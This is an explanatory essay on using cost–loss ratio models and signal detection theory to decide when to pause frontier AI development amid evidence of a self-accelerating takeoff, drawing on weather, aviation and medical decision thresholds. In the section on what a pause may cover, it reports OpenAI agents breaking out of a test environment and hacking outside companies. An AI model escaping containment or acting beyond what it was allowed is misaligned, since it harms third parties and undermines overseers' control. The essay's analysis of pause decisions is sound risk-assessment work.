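# Cost–loss ratio models for deciding when to pause AI development on signs of takeoff

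## The decision and the two ways to get it wrong

The cost–loss ratio model is a rule for deciding whether to pay for protection against an event that may not happen. Meteorologists developed it for people who act on forecasts. A fruit grower who hears that frost is possible can burn fuel to heat the orchard, or save the fuel and risk the crop. The better choice depends on the price of the fuel, the value of the crop and the chance of frost.

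People who build and regulate AI now face a similar choice. AI systems have begun to do part of the work of AI research, and some researchers suspect that progress has started, or will soon start, to accelerate itself, which is called a takeoff or an intelligence explosion. If a takeoff has begun, temporarily stopping work on the most capable models might prevent very great harm. If it hasn't, the same pause would give up the benefits of better AI and gain nothing. The evidence does not show which is the case, and continuing development without knowing is also a decision.

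### How AI could speed up AI research

AI researchers propose changes to how a model learns, write code, run experiments and read the results. Most of this work happens on computers, so an AI system can in principle do it too. *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, by the AI governance research group GovAI, argues that the effect could be large because only thousands of people work on frontier AI research today, while a company can run many copies of an AI system in parallel. Full automation could add the equivalent of millions more researchers, and their discoveries would go into better successors. GovAI thinks this could compress years of progress into months. Rodriguez warns in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that each shorter cycle leaves less time to check that a new model is safe before it helps build the next one.

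Partial automation may do much less. In 2026 Anthropic reported that its developers were producing eight times as much code as before coding agents arrived, though according to The Decoder it conceded that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. That July, Thomas Kwa of METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, analyzed what eight times the code would do for a researcher who used to spend half the working day coding (METR, 2026). If extra code can partly stand in for other kinds of work, the researcher's output is multiplied by the square root of eight, or about 2.8. If AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code, the multiplier drops to between 2.3 and 2.7. Kwa gives this as his own opinion and notes that others at METR disagree. If code cannot stand in for anything else, output can at most double, because even a researcher whose coding takes no time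 still has the other half of the job to do.

Researchers' labour is only one input to AI progress. New algorithms also require experiments, and better models also require computing power. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates on simple assumptions that AI would have to multiply researchers' labour by roughly four to nine to double the overall pace of progress. Neither she nor Kwa applies these assumptions to his figure of 2.8, but doing so gives algorithmic progress about 1.7 times as fast and overall progress only about 35 to 45% faster. The pace of overall progress could therefore rise by well under a factor of two even when researchers produce eight times as much code.

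Even a doubled pace is only a higher speed. A takeoff requires that the speed keep rising without outside help, and Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, derive the condition for it. Let *A* stand for algorithmic efficiency (the less computing power it takes to train a model to a given level, the higher *A* is), *Ȧ* for the rate at which researchers improve it, and *C* for the capabilities of the models. An elasticity, written ε, is the percentage change in one quantity that follows from a 1% change in another. Progress in *A* accelerates itself when

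$$\varepsilon_{\dot A,A} + \varepsilon_{\dot A,C}\,\varepsilon_{C,A} > 1$$

with the number of researchers and the supply of computing power held fixed. The first term is the direct effect of past discoveries on new ones. In industries from agriculture to semiconductors it lies well below one, because ideas get harder to find. The second term is the loop through AI itself, in which better algorithms make better models and better models find more improvements.

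Invented numbers can illustrate the condition. If the direct effect is 0.4 and the loop is 0.3, the sum is 0.7, and the growth rate of *A* falls by about a fifth each time *A* doubles. Progress slows unless somebody adds people or chips, even though AI is helping at every step. If the loop is 0.8 instead, the sum is 1.2 and each doubling of *A* raises the growth rate by about 15%, which is a takeoff.

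The loop can also weaken after a strong start. AI systems may write code well but lack research taste, the judgment about which experiments are worth running. Experiments may use up the available chips. Some algorithms have little room to improve, since a program that already runs at half of its possible efficiency can improve only twofold. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts" for such reasons. They also distinguish narrow abilities, which are useful for improving algorithms, from the broad ones that affect the rest of the economy, because the narrow abilities could accelerate without the broad ones. The sceptics in Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* add that each unit of progress has required more resources than the last. IFP, a think tank in Washington, acknowledges that even full automation might only keep the present trend going. But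 the simple condition also omits loops that could speed up progress, notably the one in which better models earn revenue that pays for more chips.

Cunningham and colleagues call the condition above "self-sustaining acceleration" and reserve "intelligence explosion" for the extreme case in which capabilities go to infinity in finite time. Most other writers don't make this distinction.

### Three claims that people run together

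On this definition a takeoff is a state of the world, so one may already be under way without anyone being able to prove it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, grants that it has no fixed starting moment but still finds it useful to speak of a point at which it has clearly begun. Outsiders also see little of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that when METR's researchers examined Anthropic's internal data that autumn, the company redacted most of what they found most informative. Full access does not remove the uncertainty either. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that AI is speeding up the company's research, "but it's hard to say exactly how much," in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

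People in this position can have a credence, which is a degree of belief in a claim, stated as a probability. A credence needs a definite claim, and the alarmed statements of November 2026 often contained several. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) collected some of them. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the forecasting group AI Futures Project, wrote that the intelligence explosion would apparently come in 2027. Paul Christiano, a member of OpenAI's board speaking for himself, saw a "reasonable chance" that within six months a disaster would kill very large numbers of people or someone would overthrow the government. Kokotajlo's statement is about a date and Christiano's is about a catastrophe, and neither gives a probability that a takeoff is under way now.

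The claim that *a takeoff has begun* is about the present, and it is easy to confuse with the claim that a company has reached its own alarm threshold. Anthropic's safety policy sets that threshold at progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, with AI as the plausible cause. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed it, while the company said in its share-offering documents that it "may imminently meet" it. The threshold measures the speed of progress, but a takeoff depends on the strength of the feedback loop. A company could reach double speed with the loop still below the critical strength, then slow down again as the easy discoveries ran out. The loop could also pass the critical strength while the speed-up still looked modest. Crossing the threshold is therefore evidence of a takeoff, perhaps strong evidence, but it doesn't settle whether one has begun.

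The forecast that *a takeoff will begin by a given date* deserves at least as much credence as the claim that one has begun, because a takeoff already under way would make the forecast true. Published forecasts mostly concern a nearby milestone. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) think it likely that a "superhuman AI researcher" will arrive in 2027, which is roughly the point at which a company would rather lose all of its human researchers than its automated ones. Mowshowitz puts the probability of the same event at a little under 50%. Lifland and colleagues make their forecast conditional on nobody deliberately slowing development by much, so it cannot count as evidence that a pause would fail.

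The claim that *a takeoff will end in catastrophe* is about consequences, and it can be false even when the other two are true. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but also found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

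Confusing the claim that a takeoff has begun with the claim that it will end in catastrophe leads to arithmetic errors as well as muddled debate. Suppose someone has a 40% credence that a takeoff has begun and believes that one unpaused takeoff in ten would end in catastrophe. Her credence in catastrophe is then 4%. In the cost–loss model, the probability of the event is 40%, and the loss is the harm from a catastrophe multiplied by one tenth. If she enters 4% as the probability without changing the loss, she counts the one in ten twice and understates the case for a pause tenfold. If she instead treats every takeoff as a certain catastrophe, she overstates the case by the same factor.

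### What a pause may cover

A pause is a temporary stop to improving the most capable AI models, whether or not existing models stay in use. Developers can separately stop training new models, using models for internal research, and releasing models to customers. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the systems behind Anthropic's speed-up were unreleased internal models. A ban on releases would therefore have affected that feedback loop only through lost revenue. If a company stopped only training, its existing models could keep searching for better algorithms, which it could apply when training resumed. Ending internal research use interrupts the loop more directly, but it may also deprive safety researchers of their best tools.

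There were partial examples in 2026. After OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment in July and hacked outside companies, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident had forced OpenAI to pause its model training (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). OpenAI also deactivated one of the models involved, an internal prototype, and restricted it from research use (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). The weeks-long suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 that year, which Nolan attributes to export controls, stopped the use of finished models, so it was not in itself a pause in the sense defined above.

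The other dimension is who stops. One company can pause alone while its rivals continue, or a government can require every developer in its country to pause. In June 2026, Anthropic proposed a globally coordinated slowdown or temporary pause, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic calls for global pause in AI development before humans lose control* (2026). The AI Futures Project's "Plan A", as Semafor describes it, would have the United States and China suspend frontier research for a couple of years while businesses kept installing existing AI. Many company leaders prefer the looser term "pacing". IFP calls the term vague and proposes defining it as moving people and chips away from the riskiest automated research and towards safety work or wider use of existing models. Capabilities might still improve much faster under that scheme than they do today.

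### Four outcomes and their expected cost

The simplest version of the decision has two options, pausing or not pausing, and two possible states, in which a takeoff either has begun or has not. *C* is the cost of a pause, and *L* is the expected harm if a takeoff has begun and nobody pauses. For now, we assume that a pause works completely.

| | A takeoff has begun | No takeoff has begun |
|---|---|---|
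| **Pause** | Hit: the pause costs *C* and averts the loss | False alarm: the pause costs *C* and averts nothing |
| **No pause** | Miss: the expected loss is *L* | Correct rejection: no cost |

The two ways to get it wrong are the false alarm and the miss. An unpaused takeoff counts as a miss even if luck prevents any harm, because *L* is an average over all the ways such a takeoff could go, some of them harmless or even very good. The table also leaves out harm that doesn't require a takeoff, such as the July break-in. The two outcomes in the top row may look alike to the people living through them, since a year could pass without incident whether the pause prevented a disaster or prevented nothing.

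Expected cost is a way to choose between the rows without knowing which column applies. An option's expected cost is the sum of its possible costs, each multiplied by its probability. For example, a traveller can reach the airport on a free bus or a £40 train. The train always arrives in time, but the bus doesn't if the motorway is blocked, and a replacement flight costs £300. If she thinks there is a 20% chance that the motorway is blocked, the bus has an expected cost of 0.2 × £300 = £60, so she should take the train. At 10%, the bus has an expected cost of £30, so she should take the bus. The options break even at £40/£300, or about 13%, which is the cost of protection divided by the loss it averts.

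If the traveller's credences are sound, the road will be clear four times out of five when her credence is 20%. Most of her train tickets will be false alarms, but she is still right to buy them, because five train journeys cost £200 and five bus journeys cost £300 on average. Similarly, a pause that turns out to be needless does not prove bad judgment, and neither does a miss. Fair criticism should address the credence, or the estimates of cost and loss, given what people knew at the time.

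### Old theory and a new use

Until recently, the decision whether to pause was hypothetical. Nolan reports that in July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for pacing AI development, but did not yet ask any company to slow down. In November, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier, mostly because of AI, and Lifland and colleagues responded by calling for an industry-wide pause. The Indian Express reports that by then some heads of AI companies had endorsed a slowdown, while President Trump and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia opposed one.

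The decision theory is much older than the dispute. Expected cost is a standard textbook topic, and meteorologists have tested the cost–loss rule on a long record of forecasts. Signal detection theory, the study of how to set an alarm when signal and noise overlap, came from mid-twentieth-century radar research and later spread to psychology and medicine. Even the equations for self-accelerating research extend a 1995 model of innovation by the economist Charles Jones.

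Researchers have only recently applied cost–loss models to pausing AI development, and the inputs are the weak point. A forecaster who gives a 30% chance of frost can check that figure by counting how often frost occurred on hundreds of nights with the same forecast, but there is no such record of AI takeoffs. Researchers can measure benchmark scores and, to some extent, the cost of idle chips and delayed products. Their estimates of the probability that a takeoff has begun, and of the harm to expect if it has, are still judgments, even when stated as precise numbers.

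## How the cost–loss ratio sets a threshold

The traveller's break-even point of 13% is one case of a general rule. Protection costs *C* whether or not the event happens. Going without protection costs nothing if the event stays away and *L* if it comes, so if the event has probability *p*, the expected cost of going without is *pL*. Protection is the cheaper option when

$$C < pL, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p > \frac{C}{L}$$

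The ratio *C/L* is the action threshold, *p\**. Suppose a pause costs 1 and an unpaused takeoff costs 10, in the same unit. At a credence of 5% in a takeoff, carrying on has an expected cost of 0.5, so it is better than pausing. At 30%, carrying on has an expected cost of 3, so pausing is better. The two break even at 10%. Costs of 50 and 500 would give the same threshold, because only the ratio matters. If *C* is larger than *L*, the threshold is above 100% and no credence is high enough to justify a pause.

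### When all four outcomes differ

This version assumes that a pause costs the same in both states, which may be wrong. A pause during a takeoff interrupts faster progress, so it could give up more benefits than a pause in ordinary times. Richardson, in *Predictability and economic value*, a paper from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, derives the threshold for a user who faces four separate costs. Write *K* for the cost of each outcome. A pause is cheaper when

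$$p\,K_{\text{hit}} + (1-p)\,K_{\text{false alarm}} < p\,K_{\text{miss}} + (1-p)\,K_{\text{correct rejection}}$$

Collecting the terms for each state gives

$$(1-p)\,(K_{\text{false alarm}} - K_{\text{correct rejection}}) < p\,(K_{\text{miss}} - K_{\text{hit}})$$

Call the first bracket *a*. It is the cost of a false alarm, measured against having rightly done nothing. Call the second bracket *M*, the extra cost of a miss over a hit. The condition is then (1 − *p*)*a* < *pM*, and solving for *p* gives the threshold:

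$$p^* = \frac{a}{a+M}$$

If a false alarm costs 2, a hit 4, a miss 20 and a correct rejection nothing, then *a* is 2, *M* is 16 and the threshold is 2/18, or about 11%. Harm that a takeoff would do with or without a pause adds the same amount to the hit and the miss, so it cancels out of *M*. That is why Zhu, Toth and colleagues (2001), in *On the Economic Value of Ensemble Based Weather Forecasts*, divide the cost of protection by the protectable part of the loss only. (Pauses that leak or backfire have a section of their own below.)

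### Odds and probability

Dividing both sides of the condition by (1 − *p*)*M* gives another form of the same rule:

$$\frac{p}{1-p} > \frac{a}{M}$$

The left side is the odds of a takeoff, which is the chance that it has begun divided by the chance that it hasn't. So *a/M* is a threshold in odds, while *C/L* is a threshold in probability. In the example with costs of 1 and 10, a false alarm costs 1, so *a* is 1. A miss costs 10 and a successful pause still costs 1, so *M* is the difference, *L* − *C*, or 9. The threshold is therefore odds of 1 to 9, or a probability of 10%.

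People often state the rule as "the cost of a false alarm divided by the cost of a miss". That is right if the cost of a miss means the whole loss *L* and the answer is a probability, or if it means *M* and the answer is odds. It is wrong if someone divides by *M* and reads the answer as a probability. The size of the error depends on how lopsided the costs are:

| *a* | *M* | *a/M* misread as a probability | Correct threshold |
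|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | 1.01% | 1% |
| 1 | 9 | 11% | 10% |
| 1 | 3 | 33% | 25% |
| 1 | 1 | 100% | 50% |
| 3 | 1 | 300% | 75% |

The mistake always sets the threshold too high. This matters little when a miss is far worse than a false alarm, but the error grows with the harm a person expects from a pause. Someone who regards a needless pause and a missed takeoff as equally bad should pause when the probability of takeoff reaches 50%, but under the misread formula she would wait until she was certain.

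### A test with airport forecasts

Airlines offer a rare case in which someone has written down both costs and measured what the forecasters did. In *The Value in Probabilities for Aerodrome Forecasts*, Keith and Mason studied Australian airport forecasts, which airlines use to decide how much fuel to carry. A plane needs a reserve if it may meet low cloud or poor visibility at its destination. The forecasts were yes-or-no statements, but for the trial, forecasters in Townsville, Melbourne and Sydney also recorded how confident they were, to the nearest 10%, that the weather would fall below the official minimum.

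For a flight from Singapore to Melbourne, the airline Qantas put the cost of a false alarm at $1,390 and the cost of a miss at $10,535. Keith and Mason exclude from the cost of a miss anything a hit would also have cost, so it is *M*, not *L*. Their cost ratio of 0.132 is therefore in odds, and they convert it to a probability of 0.117. If the reserve fuel costs $1,390 in good weather and bad, the simple formula gives the same probability, because the whole loss *L* is $1,390 plus $10,535, and $1,390 divided by $11,925 is 0.117. Acting at 13.2% by mistake would have cost the airline about 40 cents a flight, based on the trial's figures for skill and weather.

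The Melbourne forecasters made a much bigger error by, in effect, forecasting bad weather as soon as they thought it 2% likely. Keith and Mason attribute this to how the forecasters saw the consequences of missing an event. Forecast errors cost an average of $231 a flight at that threshold and would have cost $128, about 45% less, at the optimal one.

According to the trial's model and numbers, forecasters using the 2% threshold miss about 15% of the bad weather and issue false alarms in about 15% of the good. At 11.7%, they miss about 44% of the bad weather but issue false alarms in under 3% of the good. The 11.7% threshold is still the cheapest for this flight, because bad weather occurred only 2% of the time and catching more of it would have meant loading a great deal of unneeded fuel. People tend to judge a warning system by its misses, so they would probably prefer the 2% threshold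 here, even though it costs almost twice as much.

A short flight from Sydney into the same airport had an optimal threshold of 0.8%. If both planes were due at the same hour, no single yes-or-no forecast could have suited both. Keith and Mason conclude that forecasters should publish the probability and let the airline choose the threshold. They also find that losing forecasting skill matters fairly little when the threshold is right, and suggest that managing risk is at least as important as skill.

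### Where the rule comes from

Richardson traces the model back to a 1922 article by Anders Ångström on the value of weather warnings. The version meteorologists now use dates from 1955. Carter (1972), in *Weather Forecasts, Users' Economic Expenses and Decision Strategies*, credits Thompson and Brier with showing that users minimize their expenses over a long series of decisions if they protect whenever the probability exceeds *C/L*. Allan Murphy developed the theory in the 1960s and 1970s. Zhu and colleagues cite his work for the result that *C/L* is the best threshold if the forecasts are reliable, meaning that events forecast at 30% happen 30% of the time. Richardson later calculated how much a forecast is worth to users with different ratios.

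The ratios researchers have found in practice are low. Richardson lists 0.03 for drying raisins, 0.02 to 0.05 for orchards, 0.01 to 0.12 for loading aircraft fuel and 0.125 for gritting winter roads. People in all these trades do best to protect themselves against events they expect not to happen.

Medicine has a parallel rule. In the 1970s Pauker and Kassirer asked how probable a disease must be before a doctor should treat it without further tests. As Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, restate it, the answer is

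$$P_t = \frac{1}{1 + B/H}$$

where *B* is the net benefit of treating a patient who has the disease and *H* is the net harm of treating one who doesn't. *B* corresponds to *M* and *H* to *a*, so this is *a*/(*a* + *M*) again. It fits ordinary practice in at least some cases. Doctors may treat suspected malaria when it is not very probable, according to *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine*, but want to be nearly certain before they start chemotherapy. Pauker and Kassirer later added separate thresholds for ordering a test first, in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), and the choice between pausing now and waiting for better evidence raises the same problem.

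Doctors have not used the formula much. In *From pre-test and post-test probabilities to medical decision making*, Pistner Nixon, Momotaz and colleagues (2024) attribute this to the need to quantify every cost in advance. They avoid the problem by starting with the probability and working out how much worse one error would have to be than the other to justify treatment. If a patient has a 20% chance of disease, the odds against it are 4 to 1, so treatment is right only if failing to treat a sick patient is at least four times as bad as treating a healthy one. In one of their cases, a woman has bacteria in her urine but no symptoms, and about a 6% chance of developing them. Antibiotics would be justified only if under-treatment were about 16 times as bad as over-treatment. They judge that it isn't, and recommend watching and waiting.

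The same method works for a pause. A person with a 20% credence in a takeoff needs to decide only whether missing one would be more than four times as bad as pausing unnecessarily, which she can do without a figure for *C* or *L*. With a credence of 5% the multiple is 19, and with 1% it is 99. Many people who could not defend a dollar estimate of the loss would still have a firm view on whether the ratio is above or below four.

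In medicine, Djulbegovic and colleagues show that the formula fails when doctors define a disease by the outcome that treatment is supposed to prevent, because that outcome then enters both the probability and the loss. Confusing a takeoff with a catastrophe leads to the same double counting. They also note that the model's thresholds often look implausibly far from those doctors act on. This might mean that doctors are wrong, as the Melbourne forecasters were, or that the model leaves out something doctors care about.

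### What a forecast is worth

A threshold is useful only if the evidence can move someone's probability estimate across it. Meteorologists measure how useful a forecast is by its relative value, which compares three average costs: with no forecast (*E*₀), with the forecast (*E*f) and with perfect foresight (*E*p).

$$V = \frac{E_0 - E_f}{E_0 - E_p}$$

A perfect forecast scores 1, one that saves nothing scores 0, and one that leaves the user worse off than ignoring it scores below 0. A user with no forecast still knows the base rate, the share of occasions on which the event occurs, and uses it to choose between always protecting and never protecting, whichever is cheaper.

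Take an event with a base rate of 10% and a loss of 10. An invented yes-or-no forecast catches 80% of the events and gives a false alarm on 10% of the other occasions. Three users who differ only in what protection costs them would get very different results from it:

| Cost of protection | *C/L* | Best cost without forecast | Cost with forecast | Cost with perfect foresight | Relative value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
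| 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.20 (always protect) | 0.23 | 0.02 | −0.19 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 1.00 (either) | 0.37 | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 1.00 (never protect) | 1.05 | 0.50 | −0.10 |

The value peaks for the user whose *C/L* equals the base rate. Richardson explains why in *Obtaining economic value from the EPS*. For her, always protecting and never protecting cost the same, so the base rate doesn't help her choose between them and she has the most to gain from a forecast. A user with very cheap protection already does well by protecting every time. If she follows the forecast instead, each missed event costs her far more than she saves by skipping protection. A user with expensive protection already does well by never protecting, and following the forecast makes her pay for protection she doesn't need whenever there is a false alarm. The peak value is the hit rate minus the false alarm rate, here 0.8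 − 0.1 = 0.7.

Real forecasts behave in the same way. Richardson examined yes-or-no forecasts of rain five days ahead and found that users with a ratio near 0.3 got up to 40% of the value of perfect forecasts, while those with ratios below 0.2 or above 0.6 got none. Probability forecasts helped a much wider range of users, because each user could choose the probability at which to act, but they helped only if the user chose it well. In Richardson's temperature forecasts, a user with a ratio of 0.1 got 40% of the possible value by acting at a probability of 10%, and none by waiting until the probability passed 50%. A government with a ratio of 0.1 would be using the 50% threshold if it refused to pause until a takeoff was more likely than not.

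Takeoffs have no base rate. The nearest equivalent is a person's credence before the latest evidence arrived. A new measurement is most useful to someone whose credence was already close to her threshold. If her threshold is 0.1% and her credence is 20%, hardly any realistic benchmark result could change her decision, so even a very accurate one is almost useless to her. Two people can therefore agree on how good a measurement is and still disagree on whether it was worth making.

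### What the model assumes

The model allows only two actions, but a government can choose among many degrees of restriction. It also assumes that the costs are known. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that some losses, such as the loss of life, do not translate into dollars. Richardson argues that the rule needs only utilities, which rank outcomes and measure the distances between them. The best outcome has a utility of 1 and the worst a utility of 0. To place the cost of protection on this scale, an analyst asks the user to compare accepting that cost for certain with a gamble between the best and worst outcomes, then adjusts the chances until she has no preference. The chance of the worst outcome at that point is her threshold.

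This method also removes the assumption that the user is risk-neutral, meaning that they mind a loss of 10 ten times as much as a loss of 1. A user who minds the loss of 10 a hundred times as much has a threshold of 1%, where the simple ratio gives 10%. Richardson suspects that most users are risk-averse and so should act earlier than *C/L* implies.

A run of bad luck may ruin an operator with little capital before her results average out, so she protects more often than the standard rule recommends. Carter estimated the added expense using forecasts of cloud height at Seattle, with several degrees of protection to choose from. The standard rule led to expenses of 10.3% of the protectable losses, compared with 11.2% for the cautious strategy. That seems a modest extra expense for avoiding ruin, although the estimate comes from one airport in one winter.

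### A decision made only once

The assumption of many repetitions looks the most damaging to using the rule for a pause. Carter presents the rule as the best long-run policy for repeated operations, and treats a probability as the frequency with which an event occurs. A first takeoff can happen only once, so there is no long series over which the costs could average out and no frequency for the probability to match. Someone who pauses at a credence of 15% will most likely have paused unnecessarily, and will have no later decisions of the same kind in which the policy could make up for the cost.

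The long-run average is only one justification for the rule. A person can choose between a sure cost and a gamble even if she faces the choice only once, and her answer sets a threshold. Expected utility theory generalizes this. It starts from axioms about consistent preferences, for instance that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C, and proves that anyone who satisfies them chooses as if she were maximizing an expected value. *Rational decision making in medicine* describes it as the only known theory of choice that meets all of these axioms. Philosophers dispute some of them, especially independence, which requires that a preference between two gambles not change when the same third prospect is mixed into both. But their objections also apply to repeated choices, so they give no special reason to drop the rule for a decision made once.

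People also face many decisions only once, such as whether to have a particular operation or evacuate from a particular hurricane. Someone who chooses the option with the lowest expected cost each time will usually do well over a lifetime, because outcomes average out across different decisions as well as across repeats of the same one. This defence of using expected cost is weaker for a takeoff, because it requires that no single decision have much higher stakes than all the others together. A loss on the scale that some people fear would outweigh everything else and might leave no later decisions to average over.

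The objection that a takeoff is too unusual for cost–loss reasoning weakens the assumption of risk neutrality, but not the idea of a threshold. Without a long run of decisions to absorb a disaster, a decision maker has less reason to treat a loss of 10 as only ten times as bad as a loss of 1. The worst outcome in this model is a miss, and greater aversion to it lowers the threshold, as it did for Carter's operator with little capital. The objection is therefore more often an argument for pausing sooner, although critics often raise it as an argument against pausing. The exception is an actor that the pause itself might ruin, such as a company that would go bankrupt.

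The harder problem with a single event is that there is no track record. Weather forecasters can use theirs to correct a probability as well as to check it. In an example from Zhu and colleagues, half of a weather model's runs predict an event that occurs only 40% of the time, so forecasters can relabel the forecast as 40%. The Melbourne forecasters exaggerated the chance of bad weather, so acting when they gave a chance of 11.7% would have meant acting when the actual chance was about 7%. Keith and Mason could measure that from the record and show that it would add only $7 to the average cost of a flight. Someone with a 30% credence in a takeoff has no record to show whether it should be 15% or 60%. If her threshold is 10%, neither correction would change what she should do, but if it is 25%, a correction to 15% would.

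## Reading ambiguous evidence with signal detection theory

Evidence about a takeoff mostly consists of numbers with more than one explanation. A company's models may improve twice as fast as before because a feedback loop has taken hold, because its researchers had one very good idea, or because the tests emphasise what the new models do well. Signal detection theory separates how well an indicator distinguishes the possible states from how strong a reading should be before someone acts on it. Peterson, Birdsall and Fox worked out the theory for radar in 1954, Green and Swets brought it into psychology in the 1960s, and Ian Mason applied it to weather forecasts in 1982.

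### Discrimination and the cutoff

Suppose an auditor measures how much faster a company's models are improving than they used to. In this invented example, the measured speed-up averages 1.2 if no takeoff has begun and 2.0 if one has. Because benchmarks are noisy and progress is uneven, readings in each case follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.4. The curves overlap, so a reading of 1.7 could come from either.

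Someone who pauses on any reading above 1.6 catches 84% of takeoffs (the hit rate) but also pauses in 16% of cases without a takeoff (the false-alarm rate). Raising the cutoff to 2.0 lowers the false-alarm rate to 2% and the hit rate to 50%, but doesn't change how well the measurement distinguishes takeoffs from other cases.

An ROC curve (for "relative" or "receiver operating characteristic") plots the hit rate against the false-alarm rate for every possible cutoff. It runs from the corner that represents never pausing to the corner that represents always pausing. An indicator unrelated to takeoffs gives a straight diagonal between them, because any cutoff then flags the same share of cases in both states. As Richardson explains, the area under the curve is 0.5 for such an indicator and 1 for a perfect one. When both states produce bell curves of equal width, the indicator's power to discriminate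 is measured by *d′*, the distance between the two averages in standard deviations, which is 2 here. Better measurement can reduce both kinds of error, whereas moving the cutoff only trades one for the other. If the auditor halved the scatter, *d′* would rise to 4, and the cutoff of 1.6 would catch 98% of takeoffs with false alarms in 2% of the other cases.

Keith and Mason found that forecasters in their airport trial differed in both threshold and discrimination. At each of the three offices, one of the two forecasters they compared called bad weather more readily than the other. Discrimination varied with how far ahead the forecasters were looking. At Townsville, for forecasts up to about four hours ahead, an airline would have caught more bad weather than the forecasters did, with the same rate of false alarms, by assuming that the present weather would last. An indicator of takeoff should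 likewise do better than the assumption that the old trend continues.

### How strong the evidence must be

The likelihood ratio of a reading is how many times more probable the reading is if a takeoff has begun than if it hasn't. By Bayes' theorem, a person's odds after seeing the reading are her odds before it multiplied by this ratio. A pause is the cheaper choice when her odds exceed *a/M*, the cost of a false alarm divided by the extra cost of a miss. So she should pause when

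$$\text{likelihood ratio} > \frac{1-\text{prior}}{\text{prior}} \times \frac{a}{M}$$

where the prior is her credence before the reading. Take threshold odds of 1 to 9, as in the earlier example. With a prior of 10%, the ratio she needs is 9 × 1/9, or 1, so any evidence that favours a takeoff at all is enough. With a prior of 2% she needs 49 × 1/9, or about 5.4. The auditor's invented indicator turns these ratios into cutoffs:

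| Prior | Likelihood ratio needed | Cutoff for the measured speed-up | Hit rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.26 | 1.33 | 95% | 37% |
| 10% | 1 | 1.60 | 84% | 16% |
| 2% | 5.4 | 1.94 | 56% | 3% |
| 0.5% | 22 | 2.22 | 29% | 0.5% |

All four people agree on the costs and on how good the measurement is, but at a reading of 1.9 the first two should pause and the last two should carry on. The person with a prior of 30% would pause without any evidence, and only a low enough reading would change her mind.

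The needed ratio is also the slope of the ROC curve at the best cutoff. Lowering a cutoff slightly raises both the hit rate and the false-alarm rate, and the slope is the first increase divided by the second. Lowering it further is worthwhile as long as the extra hits prevent more harm than the extra false alarms cause.

The formula also explains what went wrong at Melbourne. Bad weather had a base rate of 2%, and the Singapore flight had threshold odds of 0.132, so the airline needed evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 6.5. The forecasters gave a warning at a probability of 2%, the base rate, so in effect they acted on a ratio of 1, meaning any hint of bad weather.

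The prior has to be the credence someone held before seeing the evidence. If she says 20% after studying the November data, that figure already reflects those data, and she will count them twice if she multiplies her odds by their likelihood ratio.

### What the 2026 indicators measured

The denominator of the likelihood ratio is the probability of getting the reading without a takeoff, which depends on what else could have produced the reading. The most important alternative is a bounded boost, in which AI makes researchers faster but the feedback loop is too weak for progress to accelerate itself. Ruling out other explanations, such as extra chips or a hiring spree, does not help distinguish a takeoff from a bounded boost.

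**Epoch's Capabilities Index.** Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* describes an index from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, that combines 37 benchmarks into one score. IFP reports that as of August 2026 the index showed no recent speed-up. This is not strong evidence against a takeoff, because a takeoff would probably show first in unreleased models that a company uses internally. The index also provides a rare past case of a speed-up. Epoch believes that a faster trend began in early 2024, and few people think a takeoff began then, so benchmark progress can speed up for other reasons.

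Anthropic computes its own version of the index, which includes internal benchmarks and unreleased models. METR's November assessment, as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, found that this score had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Overall, METR estimated a speed-up of about two on well-specified tasks, but would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists the main reservations. The index covers tasks whose answers are easy to check, which may exaggerate the improvement, and progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look faster by comparison. METR also thought the figure could be too low if automation spread to more research tasks.

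When the faster period is short, the estimated speed-up depends heavily on the starting point chosen. After the release of Mythos Preview in April 2026, Anthropic calculated that its trend had steepened 1.86-fold if the bend came at Opus 4.5, and 4.28-fold if it came at Opus 4.6, the next model in that series. The later assessment could use three more internal models, which The Indian Express reports finished training between July and October. These models matter to the argument because Mowshowitz grants that the public models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos with no lasting change in pace.

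METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. A burst of hiring, new data or a breakthrough might have started it, but Rodriguez reports that METR did not think these could explain why it lasted. METR's best guess was that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up. This estimate makes AI's contribution much harder to dismiss, but a bounded boost from AI would also produce a high percentage. The evidence for a takeoff would be stronger if each improvement in the models increased the pace of research by more than the one before.

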